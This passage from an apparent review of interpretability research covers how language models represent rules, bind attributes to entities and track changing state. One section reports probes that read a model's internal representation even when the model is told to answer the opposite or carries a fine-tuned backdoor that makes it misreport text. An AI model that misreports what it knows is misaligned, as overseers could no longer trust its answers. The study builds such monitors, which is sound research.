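| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.305 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.670 | 0.410 |
| Rhyme | 0.041 | – | 0.018 |

The rule therefore transfers, at least for objects and professions. The lower scores for nationality may come from the keys. A query for someone from China can match "Jet Li" only if the model has retrieved his nationality by the time it computes the key at his name, which would explain why the reminder helped. The model must have found rhymes mainly in some other way, because the researchers tested only questions it could answer. The language of the prompt made little difference. When the researchers moved queries between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai prompts in Gemma-27B, every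 pairing scored between 0.76 and 0.85.

### Checking for other explanations

The query might contain the answer to the source prompt instead of the rule. A representation of "cherry" would match "peach" better than "watch", so patching it in could produce the same result. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from source prompts that asked for a fruit when the list had none, and the score was still 0.80.

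The query does contain some information about the answer's position. When the patch failed, the model sometimes chose the item at the position the answer had in the source list. Averaging queries from versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions reduced this error and raised scores by 7 to 10 points. The figures in the table include this averaging.

The researchers also tested whether the keys hold the items' properties. They patched in the query for fruit, then swapped the keys of the peach and an item that fitted neither rule, such as the watch. If the heads find fruit by comparing the query with the keys, the model should now answer with the item that received the peach's key, and it did in 78.3% of cases. The query therefore holds the rule, the keys hold the items' properties, and the heads apply the rule by taking the dot product of the query and each key.

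This arrangement also suggests what should happen when a researcher adds two rules together. For any key $k$,

$$(q_{\text{fruit}} + q_{\text{vehicle}}) \cdot k = q_{\text{fruit}} \cdot k + q_{\text{vehicle}} \cdot k,$$

so an item that matches either query should score well. When the researchers patched the sum into a prompt that asked for something else, the model chose the one item that was a fruit or a vehicle 65% of the time. They describe the sum as "fruit or vehicle". But no item in these tests fitted both rules, and by the same algebra such an item should score highest of all, so the sum may favour "both" over "either".

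To test whether the model needs the filter heads, the researchers disabled them by making the last token attend only to the start of the text in those heads. Accuracy on finding the right item fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they disabled 79 random heads. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version, which has its own set of 45 filter heads, fell to 0.4%. However, disabling the heads identified for counting left accuracy at 89.8%, and disabling those for checking whether a kind of item was present left it at 98.6%. The model can evidently apply a rule to a list in other ways.

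Only 7 of the top 79 heads that produce function vectors are also filter heads, and patching the queries of all 79 gave a causality score of 0.002. The patching test favours filter heads, though, because the researchers patched only queries, and a function vector is made from the heads' outputs. Those outputs could still contain a rule. Disabling the function-vector heads reduced accuracy to 88.3%, and Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that these heads may help with the format of the answer.

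A rule is sometimes not fully separate from what the model has to do with the result. Heads identified on "find the fruit" also worked on "find the first fruit" and "find the last fruit". But a query taken from either of the latter two tasks transferred poorly to other tasks, probably because it combined "fruit" with "first" or "last".

### When the question comes first

These results all come from prompts that put the question after the list. When both prompts put the question first, patching the query almost never changed Llama's answer. In Gemma-27B, the score fell from 0.824 to 0.055. The change does not show up in accuracy, because Llama answered 99.32% of the questions correctly in either order.

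Sen Sharma and colleagues explain this with a distinction from programming. Lazy evaluation puts off a computation until something needs the result, while eager evaluation does it as soon as possible. When the list comes first, the model must evaluate lazily, because it cannot test the peach against a question it has not yet read. When the question comes first, the model can use the stored-verdict design, testing each item as it reads it and marking the one that matches.

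They first tested this by erasing the marks, replacing the activations at each item with activations for the same word in text that asked no question. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came before the list but stayed at 96.1% when it came after, as expected if the items then had no marks to erase. Even 46.1% is well above the 20% that guessing would give on a list of five, so the model probably had some other way to find the answer.

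In a second experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues put a mark on the wrong item. In their example, the prompt is "Which one is the vehicle?" followed by a list containing a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife. They replaced the activations at "monkey" with those from a run where the target was an animal and the monkey was the right answer. They replaced the activations at every other item with those from runs where that item was a wrong answer. For example, those at "watch" came from a run where the target was furniture. After these replacements, only the monkey carried a mark, although the target in the prompt was still a vehicle.

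They combined this with a patch at the end of the prompt, copying the residual stream at the last two tokens, one layer at a time, from a run that asked for the fruit. When they patched an early layer, the model chose the monkey, presumably because later layers still read the marks, but when they patched a late layer, it chose the peach, because the patch copied the other run's decision. When the question came after the list, planting the mark made almost no difference.

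The monkey's mark came from a question about animals, but it worked for a question about vehicles. The mark seems to record that an item passed a test but not which test, as the stored-verdict design predicts.

The model keeps the rule when the question comes first. In Gemma-27B, a query from a question-first prompt redirected the answer in 19% of question-last prompts, and a query from a question-last prompt did so in 41% of question-first prompts. So the filter heads still have some influence, though the marks usually have more.

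The order of the question and the list can therefore be enough to determine whether a model's choice depends on a rule represented separately from its targets or on judgments stored with each target. A researcher who tested only question-first prompts could wrongly conclude that the model has no rule that can be transferred to other targets. The order also matters in practice because developers usually put standing rules in a system prompt, before the material they apply to. If the model handles those rules like the question about fruit, it may judge each item as it reads it, and changing the rule's representation at the end of the prompt may be too late to affect those judgments.

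### Evidence from multiple-choice questions

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt also found signs of stored verdicts on multiple-choice questions. The activations at the line break after an option often contain a linearly readable signal of whether that option is correct. An eager model could store its verdict there, but the signal's presence doesn't show that the model uses it.

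The forum post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that such signals cannot be the main mechanism. When a question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model cannot judge the first hand until it has read the second. The author also measured which heads in Llama 3 models contribute directly to the correct answer, and found nearly the same heads whether the question came before or after the options. This counts against a complete change of mechanism, but the measurement leaves out indirect effects. The author also acknowledges that the same heads could read stored verdicts in one case and do something else in the other. The planted-mark experiment is stronger evidence on this point because changing the verdicts changed the answer, although it covered only simple questions about categories.

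On harder questions, the order can also affect accuracy. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compared prompts with a background passage before or after the question and options. Accuracy was 14.72 percentage points lower when the passage came last. The activations at the options cannot reflect a passage that comes later, so the model has to compare the options with the passage at the end. Replacing those activations with ones from the passage-first prompt recovered 6.0 points. Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering reduced the gap to 7.47 points, perhaps because each new token gave it another chance to make the comparison.

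### Rules about patterns

A rule can also depend only on how items relate to one another. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests two such rules using random tokens. Under the rule ABA, the third token repeats the first, as in "iac, ilege, iac", while under ABB it repeats the second. After two examples of ABA, a model that reads "ks, ixe" should continue with "ks". Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of these problems right. Because the tokens are arbitrary, the model cannot get the answer from associations between particular words.

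The researchers propose that the model solves the problem in three stages. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark the third token of each example as an A or a B, according to which earlier token it matches. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that letter currently stands for, here "ks", and copy it.

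To separate a token from its part in the pattern, they used pairs of prompts in which the same token played different parts:

- **ABA:** iac, ilege, iac; then ks, ixe
- **ABB:** ilege, iac, iac; then ixe, ks

The example ends in "iac" in both prompts, but "iac" is an A in one and a B in the other. The correct answer is "ks" in both. If the researchers patch an activation from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt and it represents only the token, the answer should stay the same. If it represents the token's part in the pattern, the model should switch to ABB and answer "ixe". They measured the switch with the score

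$$s = \big(f(c^*)[\text{ixe}] - f(c^*)[\text{ks}]\big) - \big(f(c)[\text{ixe}] - f(c)[\text{ks}]\big),$$

where $c$ is the ABA prompt, $c^*$ is the same prompt with the patch, and $f(c)[y]$ is the model's logit for $y$, its score before conversion to a probability.

The patch changed the pattern at the third token of each example in the early layers and at the end of the prompt in the middle layers, where the proposal puts symbol abstraction and symbolic induction, respectively. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped "ks" and "ixe" in the unfinished example. After this swap, patches in later layers changed the token. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers started with low-scoring heads instead, they had to disable almost every head in the model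 to get the same result.

The A and B marks depend partly on their tokens. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were also more alike when the tokens were the same. But part of each output generalised to new tokens, since a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was over 98% accurate with an entirely different set.

The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.86. This is consistent with the small overlap between function-vector heads and filter heads, because symbolic induction heads and filter heads have different roles. Symbolic induction heads write the predicted part into the residual stream, and the retrieval heads' queries then mostly represent that part. A retrieval head therefore works rather like a filter head, with its query representing what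 to find and its keys representing the candidates.

Yang and colleagues found the three stages in every model they tested from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. The researchers also found the stages in analogies between strings of letters and between words, but the word analogies relied on partly different heads. So the tasks share an overall procedure, but no single set of heads handles every abstract rule.

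Later work suggests that the examples in a prompt activate this mechanism more than they create it. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* found the three stages with only one example, when accuracy was 17%. Patching in activations from a prompt with more examples raised accuracy to 88%. With no examples, function vectors raised accuracy to as much as 86%, but only if the retrieval stage was intact. So a vector can supply the rule, but the model needs other components to connect the rule to the right token. Patches at the induction stage also worked between prompts with no tokens in common, although a later version of the paper, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), describes the patches' independence from the tokens as partial.

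### What makes separate rules emerge

Some architectural features of transformers, such as separate queries and keys, seem suited to keeping rules and items apart. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether these features or the training data matter. They trained small models from scratch on the ABA and ABB task, with one example in each prompt.

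They measured separateness by trying to change the rule without changing any token. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the activations at the example's third token over many ABA prompts, giving $\hat{e}_{A,\ell}$, and over many ABB prompts, giving $\hat{e}_{B,\ell}$. On a new ABA prompt they then replaced one average with the other at that position:

$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \hat{e}_{A,\ell} + \hat{e}_{B,\ell}$$

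The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the opposite rule's answer. The test prompts use new combinations of tokens, so a high flip rate means that the model represents the rule in much the same way whatever the tokens are.

More varied training data produced higher flip rates. With 50 different tokens in training, the flip rate was 0% when the model first reached 95% accuracy. With 100 tokens it was 5%, and with 500 or more it was close to 100%. In models trained with 100 tokens, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. The flip rate was near zero with 200 training prompts and 100% with 100,000, but the models trained on few prompts had memorised them and failed on new ones.

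In another test, the models did well on new prompts without representing the rule separately. Li and Webb restricted some tokens so that they appeared only as A or only as B during training. When every token was restricted, a model could identify the rule from the third token of the example alone, by learning which tokens went with which rule. Accuracy on new prompts of the same kind stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell from 98% with no restricted tokens to almost zero. When Li and Webb reversed the restrictions, so that tokens trained as A now appeared as B, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those trained with a much larger vocabulary still succeeded.

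In the same way, a model whose training data paired every deletion with a draft might never learn to represent deletion separately.

Li and Webb then removed the architectural features one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. They gave each position its own MLP weights, used the same matrix for queries, keys and values, and replaced the dot product with a small network that learned to score matches. The first two changes left the flip rate at 100%, and the third reduced it to about 90%. A plain MLP with no attention also reached 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. Variety in the data therefore mattered far more than these features, at least for learning to represent the rule.

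The small transformers may apply the rule differently from large models. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not the symbolic induction or retrieval heads found in large models. Instead, they gradually rotated the representations at the last position until the part that the output layer reads encoded the correct token. Li and Webb suggest that the missing heads may develop only with a greater variety of rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies.

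Models trained with 50 or 100 tokens first learned a statistical shortcut, but their flip rates rose sharply if training continued long after they had mastered the task. A much smaller transformer, with two layers instead of twelve, did not learn the shortcut, perhaps because it lacked the capacity. Its flip rate was already 96% when it first became accurate. It is not yet known whether the same happens in large language models, which have far more capacity and are trained on far more varied data.

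## How attributes are tied to the right entity

A model that represents deleting and can find the drafts in a list must also track which file to delete and which to email. Most research on this kind of tracking uses facts about people instead of instructions. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt gave models a passage saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. A model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the passage links Thailand (the attribute) to Bob (the entity), so the model's activations must contain that link.

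### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives both members of a pair a matching tag, the binding ID. The activation at a name or a country is then the sum of two parts:

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k)$$

Here $E_k$ is the entity in pair $k$ and $A_k$ is its attribute. The $f$ terms represent the content, such as "Alice" or "France", and the $b$ terms represent the ID. IDs start at zero, so Alice and France have ID 0, while Bob and Thailand have ID 1. The vectors $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$ can differ, as long as later layers treat them as a match. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute with Bob's ID.

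The researchers tested this on LLaMA-30B, starting with the content. Suppose the first country in another passage is Peru, and they copy the activation at "Peru" over the one at "France". The copy contains Peru and ID 0, so the model should now place Alice in Lima and leave Bob in Bangkok. The model behaved as predicted. When the researchers also replaced Alice's activation, the model linked the new name to the new country and had almost no preference between countries when they asked about Alice.

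A model might also link Bob to Thailand just because the two words are close together. To test this, the researchers altered the position information that attention uses so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, and the answers barely changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later, no matter who lived there.

The most direct test swapped the IDs and left the content alone. Over many passages, the first and second countries have much the same content on average, so subtracting one average activation from the other leaves mainly the difference between their IDs:

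$$\Delta_A = \mathbb{E}[Z_{A_1}] - \mathbb{E}[Z_{A_0}] \approx b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

Adding $\Delta_A$ at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should make the model answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. The table shows how often the answers still matched the original passage.

| IDs swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
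| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets restored the original answers because each name again matched its own country. If the swaps had simply damaged the activations, swapping both sets should have done more harm than swapping one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The researchers then mapped which vectors could serve as IDs, this time in LLaMA-13B. They erased the difference between the two pairs' IDs, which reduced accuracy to chance (50%), and gave the pairs new IDs from a two-dimensional plane. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the new IDs were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart, even for many IDs that the model had not assigned itself. Binding IDs therefore seem to occupy a continuous space in which the model confuses pairs more easily the closer their IDs are.

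IDs estimated from one task can also work on another, at least for some tasks. On passages about three people, where guessing would give 33%, LLaMA-30B scored 88% with IDs estimated from the same task. It scored 87% with IDs from passages that listed all the names before the countries, 71% with IDs from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with IDs from short biographies. Binding IDs became more effective as models grew larger, but Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model bound the attribute directly to the entity instead of using IDs.

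### Order as a tag

Later work found that the tags largely record order. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes a 2024 study that found a few directions in an entity's activation that encode whether it came first, second or third. Patching along these directions tied the entity to a different attribute. Researchers call these tags ordering IDs. This fits the earlier position test, since a model can label Bob "second" as it reads and keep that label when a researcher later changes his apparent position.

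*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how models use ordering IDs in short stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, so it has to combine a character, an object and a drink. If asked what Bob believes the cup contains, it should answer "unknown".

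The researchers found a repeated pattern that they call a lookback. The model copies a reference to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the information that the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the place where the model will need that information. When an attention head's query, computed from the pointer, matches a key computed from the address, the head copies the payload. Answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks:

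1. **Binding lookback:** The activation at "coffee" contains the address "second character, second object" and the payload "second drink". The question puts a matching pointer at the last token, which retrieves "second drink".
2. **Answer lookback:** "Second drink" now serves as the pointer. It matches an address at "coffee", and the payload is the word itself.

To test for the second pointer in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the researchers used another story in which Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were different. The correct answer to the same question was "tea", the first drink in that story. They copied the residual stream at the last token from this story's run into the original run. From layer 56, this made the model answer "tea", so the model had already retrieved the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer", which was the first drink in the original story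 but the wrong answer to the question in both stories. The patch had evidently transferred "first drink" without the drink's name, which the model then looked up in the original story.

To find the original references, the researchers had to combine two interventions. Swapping the ordering IDs at the characters and objects changed both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same. The answer changed only when the researchers also froze the activations at the drinks, which kept the old addresses in place.

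A similar problem arose when the story said that one character could watch the other. Patching the sentence about who could see whom changed the answer up to about layer 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both places were patched. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between a pointer and an address when only one place is patched. Kadu and colleagues described this limitation of single-site patching.

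### When order is not enough

Ordering IDs work well for two or three pairs, but longer lists need something more. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item. They separated them by patching between two prompts:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- **Source:** Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea. The question is what Ann loves.

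The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the source prompt into the original prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The model answers "tea" without this patch, but with it the answer depends on what the copied activation refers to.

| Mechanism | What the activation refers to | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
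| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |

With 20 groups in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on the positional mechanism for groups at the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, that mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one that position would pick out, so the model still seemed to have approximate positional information. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise and compensated for this imprecision.

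The researchers then wrote a formula for how strongly the model favours the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms pick out, and the $w$ terms are learned weights. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ varies with the group's place in the list. The other two terms each favour a single group. The researchers compared the formula's predictions with Gemma's probabilities on a scale where 1 means identical. The full formula scored 0.95 on average. A version that used position alone and always picked the exact group scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. A version that kept all three mechanisms but limited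 the positional term to a single group scored about 0.85.

The balance between the lexical and reflexive mechanisms depends on which word the question asks for. Because attention only covers earlier text, the activation at "tea" can contain "Tim", but the activation at "Tim" cannot contain "tea". The model can therefore answer "What does Tim love?" by finding the food with "Tim" stored beside it, but for "Who loves tea?" it has to rely more on a direct pointer to "Tim". Consistent with this, removing the reflexive term from the fit lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer was the first item in its group, and removing the lexical term lowered it from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer was the last item. In each case, removing the other term had little effect.

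A simpler explanation of the reflexive result would be that the patch copied the answer itself. To rule this out, the researchers changed the source answer to "cod", a word absent from the original prompt. The patch no longer made the model give the source answer, as expected if it had copied a pointer to a word that was not there. Patching one layer later did make the model answer "cod", since by then it had retrieved the word.

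The main pattern held in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two did all ten. When the researchers put long filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise, particularly in the first half of the list. They suggest this may help explain why models often overlook material in the middle of long prompts.

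*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also found order and the identity of the queried word in separate subspaces of the queries and keys. Models confuse binding IDs that are close together, and an item in the middle of a long list has close neighbours on both sides. If instructions work like these lists, a model given a different action for each of 20 files may be most likely to make mistakes on the middle files, often by applying a neighbouring file's action.

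### Separating the entity from the relation

In these experiments, every pair in a passage usually had the same relation, such as "lives in" or "loves", so the ID did not need to record the relation. Instructions vary more, since "delete" and "email" are different relations to a file. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies passages with several relations for each person. One passage says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. To complete "Sean to Perm, Jose to", the model has to infer that the prompt is about where people live.

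The researchers numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance, so "Berlin" has the coordinates (2, 2). They then fitted a linear map from the activations at each attribute to its two coordinates. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a few dimensions were enough to recover both coordinates almost perfectly, and the attributes formed a rough grid, with people along one direction and relations along the other.

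Interventions on the activations also suggest that the model uses this grid. Moving the relation coordinate at "Perm" by one step lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the answer for the next relation. Moving the person coordinate at "Jose" shifted the logits in the same way toward the answer for the next person. Disturbing the activations within the grid's subspace greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing a random subspace had little effect. A researcher can therefore edit the model's representation of the relation separately from that of the entity. An instruction would require a similar separation between an action and its target.

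The grid reflects more than order, since attributes with similar relations, such as hating one job and disliking another, had similar coordinates. It also kept its shape when the researchers reordered the facts about the second and third people. Its location in the activations varied with the topic, so a map fitted to one topic worked on another only after a shift that the researchers estimated from both topics. The passages were synthetic, and both models had 8 billion parameters.

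### How binding develops during training

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 38 million parameters to read simple programs. In "b = 8, q = b, z = q", for example, the value of z is 8. Each program had 17 lines, including irrelevant assignments and a final request for one variable's value. The answer could be up to four assignments away.

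The model learned in three phases:

- **Guessing digits:** For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer should be a number. Its accuracy was about 12%, close to chance.
- **Relying on early lines:** Between about 1,200 and 14,000 steps, accuracy rose to 56%. The model usually chose the number on the first or second line, which often worked because long chains tended to start there.
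- **Following the chain:** From about 34,000 steps, accuracy rose to 99% and eventually passed 99.9%, whatever the length of the chain or the position of the answer.

In the final phase, attention heads in the middle layers pass the number from "b = 8" to "q = b" and then to "z = q". One head helps with both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses part of its method instead of learning each step separately.

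The model kept its shortcut after it learned the general method. If the answer was on the first line, it still copied that number to the last token almost immediately. It followed the chain mainly when the shortcut would fail. A researcher who tested only programs with the answer on the first line would mostly find the shortcut and could miss the general method.

The trained model also represented variables' values and names separately. Wu and colleagues found 10 components of the activations that encoded a variable's numerical value and 26 that encoded its name. Swapping only the value components changed the value as intended in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name components had the intended effect in 87%.

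Training data affects binding as well as abstract rules. Li and Webb trained small models on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". They then swapped the average binding IDs and measured how often the answer switched to the other attribute. The switch rate was 100% when tokens could fill any role in training, but 44% when each token always filled the same role. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. A network without attention also reached 100%, so binding IDs do not depend on attention.

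### Reading whole statements from activations

If a model stores content and binding separately, a researcher can read both and combine them. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this with Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their probes turn the model's activations into statements such as "Greg works as a nurse".

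Four simple probes check each token for a name, a country, an occupation or a food. On a text about Greg the nurse and Laura the physicist, they would find two names and two occupations, but not who does which job. To recover the pairs, the researchers looked for the part of the activations that contains the binding IDs. They first erased the difference between two pairs' IDs, so that the model could only guess. Then they considered pushing the entity's activation in a direction $x$ and the attribute's in a direction $y$, and measured the resulting probability $F(x,y)$ of the correct answer. If $x$ and $y$ form a matching pair of IDs, $F$ should rise above 0.5. The matrix

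$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

shows which pairs of directions have an effect together that neither has alone. The researchers kept the 50 strongest directions of the model's 5,120, and used them to score how well the activations at two tokens match:

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} Z_t$$

The columns of $U$ are the 50 directions, and the diagonal matrix $S$ gives their strengths. For each country, occupation or food, the method chooses the name with the highest score.

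The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. They then tested the probes on new template sentences, short stories and Spanish translations of the stories, and compared the results with the model's own answers to questions about the text. In one adversarial test, they began the prompt with "Always answer the opposite." In another, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish text, as a hidden backdoor might. The table gives the overlap between the extracted statements and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The figures in brackets give the share of texts for which the extracted statements were exactly the six true ones.

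| Text | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 (100%) | 0.99 (97%) |
| Short stories | 0.98 (93%) | 0.90 (55%) |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 (40%) | 0.78 (26%) |
| Template sentences, told to answer the opposite | 0.49 (7%) | 0.99 (98%) |
| Short stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.48 (4%) | 0.90 (55%) |
| Spanish stories, with backdoor | 0.00 (0%) | 0.68 (9%) |

The instruction to answer the opposite made the model's answers far less accurate but barely affected the probes. With the backdoor, the probes still recovered much of the information that the model's answers misreported. They rarely got a whole story right, partly because the stories were in Spanish, and the food probe found the right foods in only 58% of the translated stories. In both cases, the model seems to have represented the text correctly but given answers that did not match it. The probes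 therefore show how the model has interpreted a text, but they do not predict its answers.

A control experiment shows how much the pairing step matters. The simple probes were at least 99% accurate on the template sentences, but when the researchers replaced the binding subspace with 50 random directions, the overlap between the extracted and true statements fell from 0.99 to 0.33. Pairing the right words at random would give a similar figure. For example, if three of the six extracted statements are correct, the extracted and true sets share three of nine distinct statements. A monitor could therefore detect every word correctly and still match facts to people no better than chance.

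Binding can also go wrong before the model answers. The researchers wrote texts that stated the genders of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the model's answers and the binding scores were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, though the scores were much less biased than the answers. The stereotype seems to affect how the model binds the facts as well as how it reports them. However, some of the bias in the scores may have come from the method. When Dai and colleagues used their grid on other models in the same kind of test, they got 95% of pairings right when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it contradicted it.

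Propositional probes have only handled small, closed sets of facts. Each type of word came from a list of 14 to 60 possibilities. A word's type alone identified the relation, since an occupation could only be someone's job. With three people in the text, the binding score did not clearly distinguish the second from the third.

### From facts to actions

Almost all of this evidence concerns attributes that stay the same while the model reads. Feng and colleagues noted that their probes did not yet cover changes of state or the binding of roles to their fillers. Work on both has since begun. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found that models apply a swap between two boxes mainly when they answer a question, instead of rewriting what each box contains. Dawlah and colleagues tested the part of the residual stream that holds content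 the model can readily put into words, and found no causal evidence there that agents or patients are bound to their roles.

Actions also differ from attributes because a model can describe an instruction correctly and still carry it out wrongly. For example, it can say that it was told to delete the draft and then delete the report, just as Tulu-2 represented the texts correctly but misreported them. To extend binding IDs to actions, researchers would therefore have to change the link between the action and its target, then check both what the model says and what it does.

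For example, researchers could estimate the difference between the IDs of the first and second files from many two-part instructions, then swap the files' IDs in "delete the draft and email the report". If the model uses binding IDs to carry out instructions, it should call its tools to email the draft and delete the report. Swapping the IDs at the verbs as well should restore the original behaviour. In both cases, the model should leave a third file that the instruction does not mention untouched. Because the verb comes first, the model might instead store "delete" directly at "draft", as in the lexical mechanism. Swapping the IDs would then have little effect, and the researchers would have to patch the stored verb to find the link.

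## Whether an action changes only the object named

An instruction to delete the draft should remove one file and leave everything else as it was, including a different file that is also called "draft". Most of the experiments on binding cannot test this, because the facts in them never change. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced a task in which the facts do change. A short text describes what several boxes contain, then lists operations that change the contents, and the model must work out what a box contains at the end.

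The usual version has seven boxes and three operations. Box 0 might hold an apple, Box 1 a peach, and Box 2 a clock and a jar. The operations might then be to put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2, and move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. Afterward, Box 1 should contain the peach, the watch and the apple, and Box 2 should contain only the clock.

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, gave models up to 12 operations. They scored changed and untouched boxes separately, because a model can answer a question about an untouched box by copying from the opening description. Llama 7B was right about 97.9% of the untouched boxes and 4.3% of the changed ones. Extra training on code helped, especially in larger models. The best model they tested, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama trained to follow instructions, was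 right about 64.9% of the changed boxes.

### Looking up a box that never changes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed study of the mechanism. It used descriptions without operations and traced how Llama-7B finds what a box contains. Four groups of attention heads, 72 heads in total, together matched the accuracy of the whole model. The first group gathers information at the box's label in the description. The second carries it to the same label in the question, and the third carries it to the last token. The fourth uses it to find the object and copy its name.

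The information that passes between the groups is mostly the object's position in the list, much like the ordering IDs found in later work. When the researchers patched these heads from a prompt asking about the third box into one asking about the first, the model answered with the third object in the new prompt.

Fine-tuning strengthened this circuit rather than replacing it. Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82% of these questions right, compared with 66% for the original. The same 72 heads alone recovered 88% or 89% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and the rest came from additional heads doing the same jobs. When the researchers copied the fourth group's outputs from a fine-tuned model into the original, the original did as well as the fine-tuned one.

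But better lookup helped little with changes. When Kim and colleagues gave the full task to one of the same arithmetic models, it got only 5.9% of the changed boxes right.

### No running record of the boxes

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the operations themselves, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. They first asked whether the model updates a record of all the boxes as it reads. If it does, the activations at the end of the text should show where every object is, whichever box the question is about.

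Two sets of linear probes were trained on the last token before the answer. The global probes predicted which box each object was in, if any. The local probes predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question. On objects mentioned in the text, the local probes were almost 90% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. The global probes stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

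The local figure overstates how well the probes work, because most objects are not in the box in question. The local probes detected 63% of the objects that were in the box, and only 57% of the objects they flagged were there. The global probes could also have missed a nonlinear record or one kept at another token. Tang and colleagues checked one likely place, the box number in each operation, and found little sign of the box's updated contents there.

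The model seems to collect the relevant objects and operations all at once, rather than waiting for the question and then working through the operations in order in successive layers. If it worked through them in order, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they were not.

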